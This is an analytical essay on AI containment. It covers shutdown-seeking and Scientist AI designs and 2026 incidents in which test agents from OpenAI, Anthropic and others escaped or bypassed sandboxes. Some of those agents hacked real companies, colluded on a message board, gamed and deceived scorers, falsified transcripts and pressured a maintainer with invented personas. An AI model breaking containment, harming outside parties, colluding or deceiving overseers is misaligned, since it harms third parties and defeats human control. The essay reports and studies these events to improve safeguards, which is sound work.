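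It might also have caught the jammed valve. Suppose the Scientist AI considered two theories about the tank and gave a 0.5% chance to the one in which the valve is shut. It would put the chance of an overflow at about 0.05%, five times the limit, and block the plan. This works only if the AI considers that theory and gives it a sensible probability. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that many machine-learning methods make wrong predictions with high confidence in new situations. Considering every theory that fits the data would in principle fix this, but doing so exactly would take far too much computation. Approximate methods should get closer to the right answer as developers use more computation, though developers may not know how close the result is.

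It is also easier to specify that an AI should have no goals than to guarantee that it has none. Training might produce an unintended goal, as it might in an oracle. People could also turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and then acting on its answers.

### An AI whose main goal is to shut down

A third design deliberately gives the AI the main goal of getting itself shut down. If it fails at that, its second goal is to do useful work. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops this idea from an earlier suggestion. An AI with almost any other aim has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the aim afterwards. A company that waits until a system is dangerously capable before shutting it down may therefore be too late.

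The AI would run inside two sandboxes, one within the other. Developers would make the outer one as strong as possible and the inner one deliberately weak, with an off switch between them. An AI of modest ability couldn't reach the switch, so it would do its work, but a more capable one would break out of the inner sandbox and switch itself off.

Developers would have to make sure that every dangerous ability also gave the AI an easy way to reach the switch. For instance, they could set up a public web page and shut the AI down as soon as anyone visited it. If the AI gained unrestricted access to the internet, or learned to manipulate people into opening web pages for it, the quickest way to achieve its main goal would be to visit this page or get someone else to open it.

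The arrangement is a kind of tripwire that the AI has a reason to set off. It could also discourage the AI from failing capability evaluations on purpose, since the AI would gain nothing by hiding an ability it could use to reach the switch.

Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has many doubts about the idea and sets out what would have to be true for it to work. He gives an informal proof that developers would never build a dangerous AI, based on four assumptions:

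- For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is enough to escape from the inner sandbox.
- Developers will test a system between those two levels before they try a stronger one.
- That system will go straight to the switch and press it.
- The developers will then stop building stronger systems.

Suppose that, on some scale of ability, an AI can reach the switch at 6 and becomes dangerous at 10. If developers test a system at 4 and then one at 7, the second shuts itself down, which warns them. If they jump from 4 to 11, the first system that can reach the switch is already dangerous. So the design works only if progress is gradual, as Christiano expects and Yudkowsky doubts.

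The third assumption depends on alignment. This design fails unless training instils the goal of shutting down in a harmless form, whereas a gatekeeper can work with an AI whose aims nobody knows. Conitzer worries that the AI might first create other AIs to make sure it stayed off, or delay while it rearranged the world to make its plan more certain. It might also shut itself down by blowing up the world. An AI that had also learned always to finish its tasks might put off the shutdown until the work was done. And if the AI failed to reach the switch for years, people might come to depend on it completely before it succeeded.

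He is no more confident about the people in charge. After a shutdown, a company that still wanted the work done would be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox a little and restart the AI. If the company kept doing this, the AI would eventually need dangerous abilities just to reach the switch.

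## The OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face in July 2026

In early July 2026, OpenAI repaired an internal service that its agents had been using to get out of a test environment, then resumed the tests, much as Conitzer had feared. Within a week, agents had broken into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI gave its account of what went wrong in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August alongside a longer technical report.

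### A hacking test with the safeguards off

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. In each of its 898 tasks, the agent gets a program with a specified weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the agent got in. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. It also left out the standing instructions and automatic reviewer that restrain its commercial products, and let some agents reason for far longer than a customer's agent can.

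OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. The agents got online by exploiting weaknesses in a software package service that OpenAI let the sandbox contact.

Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. It was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to persist with long tasks and to collaborate with other agents. About 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that tested only the models it planned to release would not have tested the model that did most of the damage. This supports METR's argument that testing just before release is too late.

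### Six weeks of warnings

The trouble began in training, on tasks unrelated to hacking. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 8 May an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on the internet, which it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent kept looking for a workaround and tried unsuccessfully to get online through the package service. Four days later another agent, also missing a file, left a note in the service asking whether anyone had it. More agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board that OpenAI had not planned. By 26 May agents had reached the internet, partly by using information from the board.

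Staff at OpenAI noticed signs of this three times before the attack on Hugging Face:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A security monitor raised an alert. The staff who investigated traced it to an ExploitGym run, and recognised that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.
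- **4 to 7 July:** The agents used the service so heavily that it crashed. Staff then discovered that someone had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses they knew about and brought up a rebuilt version. The tests resumed on 7 July.

The leaders handling the July crash did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered, although other people in the company had seen it in May and again in June. They therefore treated the crash as a software security fault. The fault was real, and they reported it to the software's maker. But OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the board and the unintended internet access were available, and rebuilding a server did not change what the model had learned. By 8 July, the model's agents had found another way online and started a new board.

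### The break-in and its discovery

On 10 July an agent found working credentials that the owners of 14 Hugging Face accounts had exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single server to administrator-level access in several clusters in less than 13 hours. OpenAI (2026) reported in an update to its first disclosure that they also used four accounts on other companies' services.

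Hugging Face noticed the attack through its own monitoring, which uses AI to separate security signals from noise. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company did not know whose model the agents used. The company had found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. It had rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement.

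Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attacker's roughly 17,000 recorded actions with other companies' commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then switched to an open-weight model on its own computers.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected. OpenAI's agents were still active on its own network. On 19 July they gained administrator control of a research cluster, and agents running on a different research model regained access to the package service using keys and code that earlier agents had left there. This broke two of Babcock and colleagues' requirements for a container, since agents could cooperate with others running at the same time and use the work of agents that had finished.

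That day a security monitor flagged unusual activity, and OpenAI began stopping the tests. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them, but the company had already replaced two while responding to the attack. Willison (2026) called this his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

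OpenAI's alarm came eight days after its agents first broke into Hugging Face, and their activity on OpenAI's own network set it off. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face's investigation.

### Why the agents kept going

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Agents were therefore more than 40 times as likely to discuss a given unsolved task as a given solved one. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and find the board. OpenAI had trained the research model not to give up, though an agent that gave up after an hour would have scored zero and done no harm.

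Training had also rewarded cheating, or "reward hacking", in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it and received a high score, which made similar behaviour more likely later. When OpenAI reviewed the records, it found that this sort of probing had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model. The company fixes most of the cheats it finds, but it also wants models to look for clever shortcuts, which are sometimes hard to distinguish from cheats.

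The message board probably grew out of training too. OpenAI teaches its models to divide up work through an official collaboration tool, and thinks the agents kept doing this when they did not have the tool. The agents also adopted one another's goals. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because it saw that this would cause real harm outside its task. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and went ahead. Some agents refused to take part. One looked at the board, reasoned that the activity was "clearly unethical" and left.

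It is hard to fully accept OpenAI's claim that the incident was an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. Developers will keep setting impossible tasks by accident, and they deliberately train models to be persistent because customers want it. Although the attack on another company was new, most of what led up to it had happened before. In May, when their tasks included finding a protein file, the agents had also built a message board and got online.

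### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, to examine the agents' behaviour. Three of their researchers spent six days at the company. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, more than 90% took part. They recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined because it might help the group.

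The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automatic scorer would check their work, although OpenAI had at first said that they wanted to steal solutions. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the research paper that introduced ExploitGym, and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had got the flag in the intended way. They spent most of their effort looking for a way to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include it, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed days earlier.

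The agents worked much like a research department. One coordinated hundreds of others and sent about 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active. Others volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own scores, so that the group could learn about the scorer. This matters for containment because developers usually base their estimates on tests of single agents, and the investigators thought the group reached several goals that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

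Some agents also falsified their own records. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7%, contained false outputs that agents had planted, all as small and obvious experiments. The agents were nearly always trying to deceive the scorer rather than people. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its scorers or monitors ultimately see. This seems hard to reconcile with the false outputs in the transcripts it handed over, unless the company means a different set of logs. Babcock and colleagues insisted on protected records because of this danger, though here the agents' written reasoning usually revealed what they had done.

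Wijk and colleagues disclose several limits of their work. There was too much material to read, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They saw no sign that the model lied to them, but could not rule it out. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI could remove confidential information before publication, and the investigators acknowledge that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in.

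OpenAI also set the scope, imposing limits that air accident investigators would not accept from an airline. Nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later, and the agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies. The investigators could therefore explain why the agents attacked, but they had no mandate to ask why OpenAI did not stop the tests in May or June. The only account of that is OpenAI's own.

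### The safeguards OpenAI had left off

OpenAI makes two claims about how its ordinary safeguards would have performed. The first comes from a test it built after the incident, which measures how often a model working on ExploitGym attacks computers outside its task. OpenAI found that this tendency "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with the software and standing instructions of a commercial product. The technical report describes part of this evidence as preliminary experiments, and "can" suggests that the reduction was not always so large.

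A hundredfold reduction would still be very valuable, but it may not be enough when a company runs a great many agents, because one agent that starts a message board can draw in hundreds of others. If one agent in 10,000 would start a board and a company runs 30,000 agents, the chance that at least one does so is about 95%. If the rate falls to one in a million, the chance falls to about 3%, but over a hundred such batches it is again about 95%. These rates are invented, but OpenAI did launch tens of thousands of agents in July.

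Using commercial settings would also have made the test less useful, because an agent told to stay within bounds may show less of what it can do. Such a capability evaluation needs a stronger container than a commercial product does, because it deliberately leaves out the measures that restrain the model's behaviour. OpenAI's container relied on a service with undiscovered flaws.

OpenAI's other claim is that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. At the time, OpenAI already used AI to read the written reasoning of many models in training and of most coding agents inside the company, but it had not applied this to the ExploitGym runs. The claim is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly. But "current" means late August, by which time OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make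 its monitors better at spotting this behaviour, and a monitor will usually do well on a case its designers have just studied.

An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. On 27 June staff received an alert, understood much of what the agents were doing, and let the run continue.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and, by 25 July, had stopped all training and use of the research model. It encrypted the model's weights and put them in restricted storage. On 18 August it announced that it was slowing model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release (Yicai's *OpenAI：暂时放缓扩展速度 包括将对最新部署模型的强化学习训练暂停两周* (2026)). In this stage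 of training, a model attempts tasks and receives scores. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August.

The lasting changes fall into three groups:

- **Isolation:** Code written by high-risk models must run inside virtual machines, behind two independent layers of network controls. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that such code can still contact, so that they no longer offer an easier way out.
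- **Monitoring:** AI must monitor the reasoning of every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For models of the more capable Astra class, this covers all work with tools.
- **Stopping a run:** The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also clarifying who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it.

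The 30-minute rule may be the most important of these because it requires staff to show that a run is safe to continue. In June, they kept the run going because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. The rule still depends on people following it, even when that means pausing an expensive run. OpenAI says it expects staff to pause, but the pause is not automatic. The company is working on systems that would end an evaluation if nobody answers the page.

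OpenAI also changed its training to reward models for recognising a broken task and asking for help or stopping, and to teach them to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds an alignment test that a model must pass before the company's own staff may use it. METR had recommended the same timing for capability tests.

### Whether learning from error worked

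There is a good case that this was the kind of failure Christiano expected to come first, a lesser one that researchers could learn from. The damage was limited. Hugging Face's public models were intact, and OpenAI's customers lost no data. Thirty-six days after disclosing its role, OpenAI published a detailed account of the causes, including several embarrassing ones, and it accepted delays to its research while it fixed them.

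However, the damage was limited partly because the agents were pursuing a test score, and OpenAI's containment had little to do with it. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Hugging Face engineer who said that the agents issued every destructive command to the company's cloud systems in a mode that only simulates the result. Agents with the same access and a reason to destroy things could have done far more harm before Hugging Face shut them out.

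The argument that learning failed is based on the six weeks before the attack. Wildavsky's method depends on correcting small errors early. OpenAI's small errors came in May and June, when it could still have stopped the agents' activity with little harm to anyone outside the company. It noticed the signs but kept the tests running or repaired only the software. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

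On balance, OpenAI learned badly before 19 July and fairly well afterwards. The failure was mostly organisational, because different people held the pieces of information that together would have justified stopping. Designing safeguards in advance does not avoid this problem, since staff must also understand what an alarm means and have the authority to act on it. OpenAI's container did set off an alarm two weeks before the attack. Advance planning could have supplied a rule for responding to it, agreed before anyone had an evaluation to finish.

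It is too early to say that the lessons were sufficient. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in September, after agents probed government websites in unexpected ways. Later that month the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. These results suggest that the behaviour behind the July incident survived the changes in training. They do not show that the new barriers failed, and the pause suggests that OpenAI had become quicker to stop.

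Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers who studied the incident doubt that better security alone will prevent another one as agents become more capable. One of the three outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident a major warning that "might be the last one we get". That may be too gloomy, given how soon the September pause followed. Still, the July agents were unusually easy to investigate because they wrote down their plans and posted them on a shared board, and more capable agents may do neither.

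They may also be much better at breaking through barriers. In December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models, with safeguards off, had broken into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, which GPT-5.6 Sol had never managed. However, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the network had no defenders and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

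## The Anthropic and UK government tests that were open to the internet

OpenAI's agents had to break through a barrier to reach Hugging Face. Within two weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents in their own tests had attacked real people and organisations. These agents did not have to break through anything because they were already connected to the internet. AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose, but Anthropic had not known that its agents had it.

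### Three incidents in 141,006 test runs

Anthropic began checking its own records on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude might have got online. Staff found suspicious runs on the first day and stopped all cybersecurity tests. By the next day they had identified three incidents, across six runs, in which a Claude model had entered a real organisation's live systems. Anthropic made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

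In each of the six runs, the model had to break into a simulated network and find a hidden flag, much as in ExploitGym. Irregular, an outside company that tests models for several developers, built the exercises. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but did not limit where the model could look for the flag. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The usual filters against hacking were off, though the models had received their normal safety training. The models used basic techniques to get into the real systems.

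Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a series of 3,000 runs would have about a 12% chance of including at least one, so a developer could easily test for this behaviour and miss it. The rate among runs that were connected to the internet may have been much higher.

### How the models acted once their targets looked real

Claude Opus 4.7 made four attempts at an exercise to find a flag on a fictional target. In one, it failed for most of the run, then came across a real company with nearly the same name. In all four, it recognised that the company was real and continued. It took passwords and several hundred rows of data, and in one run it deleted a user's account. When Anthropic later replayed the records and asked the model whether it had permission, it said yes in 75% of its answers. When asked who had given permission, it always admitted that it had none.

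Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package in a public software library, expecting the fictional company to install it. It reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that the internet it could see was simulated. It spent most of the run trying to open the account it needed for publishing, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. The package was online for less than an hour, but 15 outside systems ran it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database.

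The third model was an internal research model. Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model reached the internet while looking for it. It checked whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It then scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's systems, but stopped when it realised that the company was real.

In July Anthropic noted that the model that stopped was the newest of the three, which was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but it warned against concluding much from three incidents. It also judged the incidents to be closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. By 9 September it instead described them as serious misalignment and regretted having made strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they said.

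Replaying the records undermined the hopeful interpretation. When replays started from the point where the research model recognised the real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of them. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions and about a 90% chance within 400. Anthropic warns that the decisions may not be independent, in which case the model might have continued indefinitely.

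Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. The company showed separate copies of the model the results it had received during the incident, one at a time, and the copies rated 79% of the results as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. In replays, stronger evidence that the internet was real made the model mention the possibility more often but hardly changed what it did. An explicit statement that it had reached the public internet stopped it from publishing the package there, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

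Anthropic could not establish whether Mythos 5 was sincerely mistaken or making excuses to itself. Anthropic's tools for examining the model's internal workings gave weak evidence that it had doubts it did not express. Either way, the model could recognise signs that the situation was real when it considered them in isolation, but it carried on despite them when it had a task to finish.

### The fourth incident

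In August, while preparing records for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently, Anthropic found a batch of connected runs that its July search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and recognised that it could no longer do the task. It tried to give up, but the command failed because of an error in Anthropic's test software. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. Between attempts, it kept looking for the flag, broke into a stranger's machine and read one person's private information.

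Anthropic considers this incident less worrying than the others because the model tried to stop. It is also the clearest case of a badly built test contributing to the harm. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no other case as serious. METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own tests found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders, which is only mildly reassuring because Anthropic's initial scan missed a case.

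### The AI Security Institute's test

AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models, with their developers' misuse filters turned off. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs.

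Most of the actions were part of one long effort by a Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious ran it, but in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, though it said harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases. According to Scientific American, AISI called this its clearest example yet of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. AISI could not say how far the agent understood that the people it was dealing with were real.

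On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. The team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour it had stopped every run and isolated the machines. AISI handled its alert far better than OpenAI, whose staff had received an alert a month earlier and let their run continue. But the activity had begun on 25 July, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened.

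One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had set up. OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol used a credential that another developer's agent had left in public view. AISI ran its agents in virtual machines, but they could still leave messages and accounts for one another on the open internet, so the runs provided less independent evidence.

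Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators wondered whether incidents like these were stunts to advertise powerful models. That is hard to believe of AISI, which has no model to sell and had to admit its own mistakes.

### A barrier broken, missing or left open

News reports described many of the year's incidents as escapes, but they involved three different failures of containment:

- **Broken:** the barrier was in place, and the agent got past it by exploiting a flaw.
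- **Missing:** the testers believed that a barrier was in place, but it wasn't, or it had a gap they didn't know about.
- **Left open:** the testers knowingly allowed a connection, and the agent used it in ways they had not intended.

Besides the OpenAI case, the clearest example of a model getting past a barrier dates from April 2026. Anthropic told Claude Mythos Preview to try to get out of a sandbox, and it succeeded. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026), it then messaged a researcher and published details of what it had done.

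Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company during a cybersecurity test and changed its internal systems. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reports that the model reached the internet through a sandbox setup error. This was not an escape, although The Next Web's *Meta’s AI model hacked a real company during a safety test* (2026) called it one. Irregular had run this test too, and CyberInsider's *Meta says AI model hacked third party company during cyber testing* reports that it told Reuters the cause was the fault it had already disclosed alongside Anthropic.

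Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, cheated on a cybersecurity test by looking up the answer online, according to Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment*. The sandbox's network settings allowed some outgoing connections, including to GitHub, according to eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*. Frontier Security, which ran the test, called this a leak. AISI, whose software Frontier Security had used to build the environment, replied that users are responsible for their own settings. The model did not escape or attack anyone, despite Engadget's headline and a Reuters story, republished as DealStreetAsia's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment*, which said that the model had escaped and "bypassed" its sandbox. The cheating still matters because the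 version tested was available to the public.

Willison (2026), who keeps a running list of such incidents, also records one at Google. In May, Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a test by Irregular, and it stopped each time after identifying the company as real. Google knew by July but said nothing publicly until The Wall Street Journal asked in September. It argued that the model had done no harm. The list also includes OpenAI agents that had web access for research tasks and used it to exchange thousands of messages on public wikis.

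| Barrier | Test | What the agents did outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Broken | Claude Mythos Preview, told to try to get out | Messaged a researcher and published details |
| Broken | OpenAI's research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Broke into Hugging Face |
| Missing | Claude, OpenAI, Meta and probably Google models at Irregular | Entered real organisations' systems |
| Missing | Kimi K3 at Frontier Security | Looked up the answer |
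| Left open | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at AISI | Tried to spread malicious code and deceive people |
| Left open | OpenAI agents doing web research | Exchanged messages on public wikis |

The incidents at Irregular are better evidence of how far one contractor's error can spread than of four developers making the same mistake. Agents that were already online showed how they behave when a barrier is missing or open. They did not show whether they could have broken through it, as an agent that defeats a barrier does.

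### Why testers want the connection

Removing the internet connection makes a test safer but less informative. Without the tools a real attacker could download, a model may seem less dangerous than it is, as GPT-4 Turbo did before researchers gave it better tools. But an agent with a live connection can harm people who never agreed to take part. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, was surprised that AISI had not restricted the network at all, and thought attacks on real targets were entirely unsurprising without such limits. AISI says the risk had seemed acceptable with earlier models and that it was too slow to reconsider as models improved.

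Realism creates a risk even when testers believe the test is sealed. Hacking exercises often include realistic companies and websites, so a realistic target gives the model little reason to stop. Anthropic also trains its models largely in simulated environments, and suspects that this may bias them towards assuming they are in a simulation when they are unsure. As simulations become more convincing, agents will find it harder to notice that a barrier has failed and that they are targeting a real company.

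Testers could copy useful tools and web pages into the sandbox, which would restore some realism without a live connection. But they would have to guess what an attacker might need, and stored pages do not respond like live services. Any outside service the sandbox can still contact may also become a way out, as OpenAI's package service did.

AISI is building narrower network controls and now requires staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. Anthropic has gone a little further, asking outside testers in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) to allow no connection except to the model itself, and to check this before every evaluation. It will consider exceptions for its unreleased models after working out with the tester whether they can reliably detect and stop an agent that leaves its permitted targets. Such a check should have prevented all the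 incidents at Irregular with very little loss of realism, because nobody had meant those tests to be online.

### What the other remedies can do

Live monitoring can limit the damage when a barrier fails. Anthropic's new monitor blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic found that the monitor reliably catches the behaviour seen in the incidents, but like OpenAI, it tested its monitor on cases it already knew about.

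In Anthropic's tests of older monitors, one that reviewed records after the event flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. When Anthropic hid the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. But with the research model, the monitor noticed the attack only because the model acknowledged the harm in its reasoning. Testers might therefore do best to check each run both with and without the reasoning.

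Anthropic's commercial filters would have blocked all three incidents it disclosed in July. They also flagged more than 40% of the models' actions in each record, many before the model got online, so they would have stopped the exercise too. A monitor for hacking tests therefore has to know which targets the agent may attack.

Testers can also make sure the task is solvable. Three of the four Claude models looked elsewhere after failing to reach or break into their intended target. In some of AISI's runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules. But AISI notes that agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. A task that is solvable in principle may also be too hard for the model being tested, and capability evaluations need such tasks to find the limits of a model's ability.

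Giving the model a working way to give up may therefore matter more. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model gave up in every replay that started around the time its target went down, but when replays started after it had begun debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of them. The instruction is easy to add, and the Opus 4.6 run is an example of what can happen without it.

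Clear limits in the instructions also take little effort to write. According to OpenAI, AISI had told its agents which networks they could attack and named several systems they could not, but had not explained what they could do on the internet. Anthropic now wants testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". This is sensible, because a false statement about the environment gives the model a reason to explain away whatever it finds there.

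An instruction's effect may not last, however. In replays, a note saying that access was prohibited stopped Opus 4.7 completely. A reminder of which systems Mythos 5 could touch stopped it 90% of the time when it came immediately before the model's next turn, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. The runs in these incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and some involved about 2,000 actions. A rule given once at the start may have little effect by the end, so testers might need software that repeats it throughout the run.

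### The model's judgement and technical limits

Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Once that failed, only the model's judgement could keep it out of strangers' systems. Anthropic's staff did not stop any of the four incidents. In the Opus 4.7 run that the company studied most closely, the attack ended when the target stopped responding. Mythos 5 was preparing another malicious package when its session timed out, and Opus 4.6 used up its computing allowance. Only the research model chose to stop, and the replays suggest that this was partly luck.

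Outsiders provided some of the protection. The software library's security systems removed Mythos 5's package, and AISI relied on a maintainer who read code carefully before accepting it. Testers cannot count on either, because the next target may have weaker defences or a busier maintainer.

Developers can improve a model's judgement through training, but they may also sacrifice some of it to make the model more usable. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with extra exercises in respecting limits and another without them. It chose the second, which its employees found much more usable and which scored only slightly worse on alignment tests. The company now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake and thinks it probably contributed to the model's unusually bad conduct.

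Anthropic's newer models do better, though not well enough to replace a barrier. In a simulated exercise modelled on the incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These figures probably overstate the danger, because the software running the exercise was designed to provoke bad behaviour, and the newer models caused harm only after saying they thought the situation was simulated. However, Mythos 5 had also said it thought the situation was simulated while it was attacking real companies.

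AISI now believes that good containment should not depend on a model choosing to respect its boundaries. Its own incident tested this only in part, because the agents never tried to break out of the virtual machines that separated them from the institute's other systems, and so nobody learned whether they could have.

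## Rules that apply before release

OpenAI never released the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so a law that applied only to released models would not have covered it. METR argued in January 2025 that checks just before release come too late to prevent theft or harm from internal use. It still wanted companies to run those checks, because they can prevent harm by malicious customers.

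METR also recommended steps that companies could take earlier. They should forecast a model's abilities before training it, and avoid building one that their safeguards can't handle. They should publish how they decide whether to train larger models, disclose dangerous abilities even in models they haven't released, and give whistleblowers much stronger protection. METR favors disclosure because the public bears the risk of a secret model without having agreed to it. But secrecy makes theft a little harder, so METR would let companies withhold some details, much as security researchers delay announcing a flaw.

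### The European inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can ask a company to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw the model or recall it.

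The Commission began by sending requests for information, which more than 30 AI companies had received by 26 August, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The first requests covered security, testing by outsiders and the monitoring of models in use. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

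In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected any EU-based organisations.

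The European Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or delay them until January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It has not found that either company broke the law.

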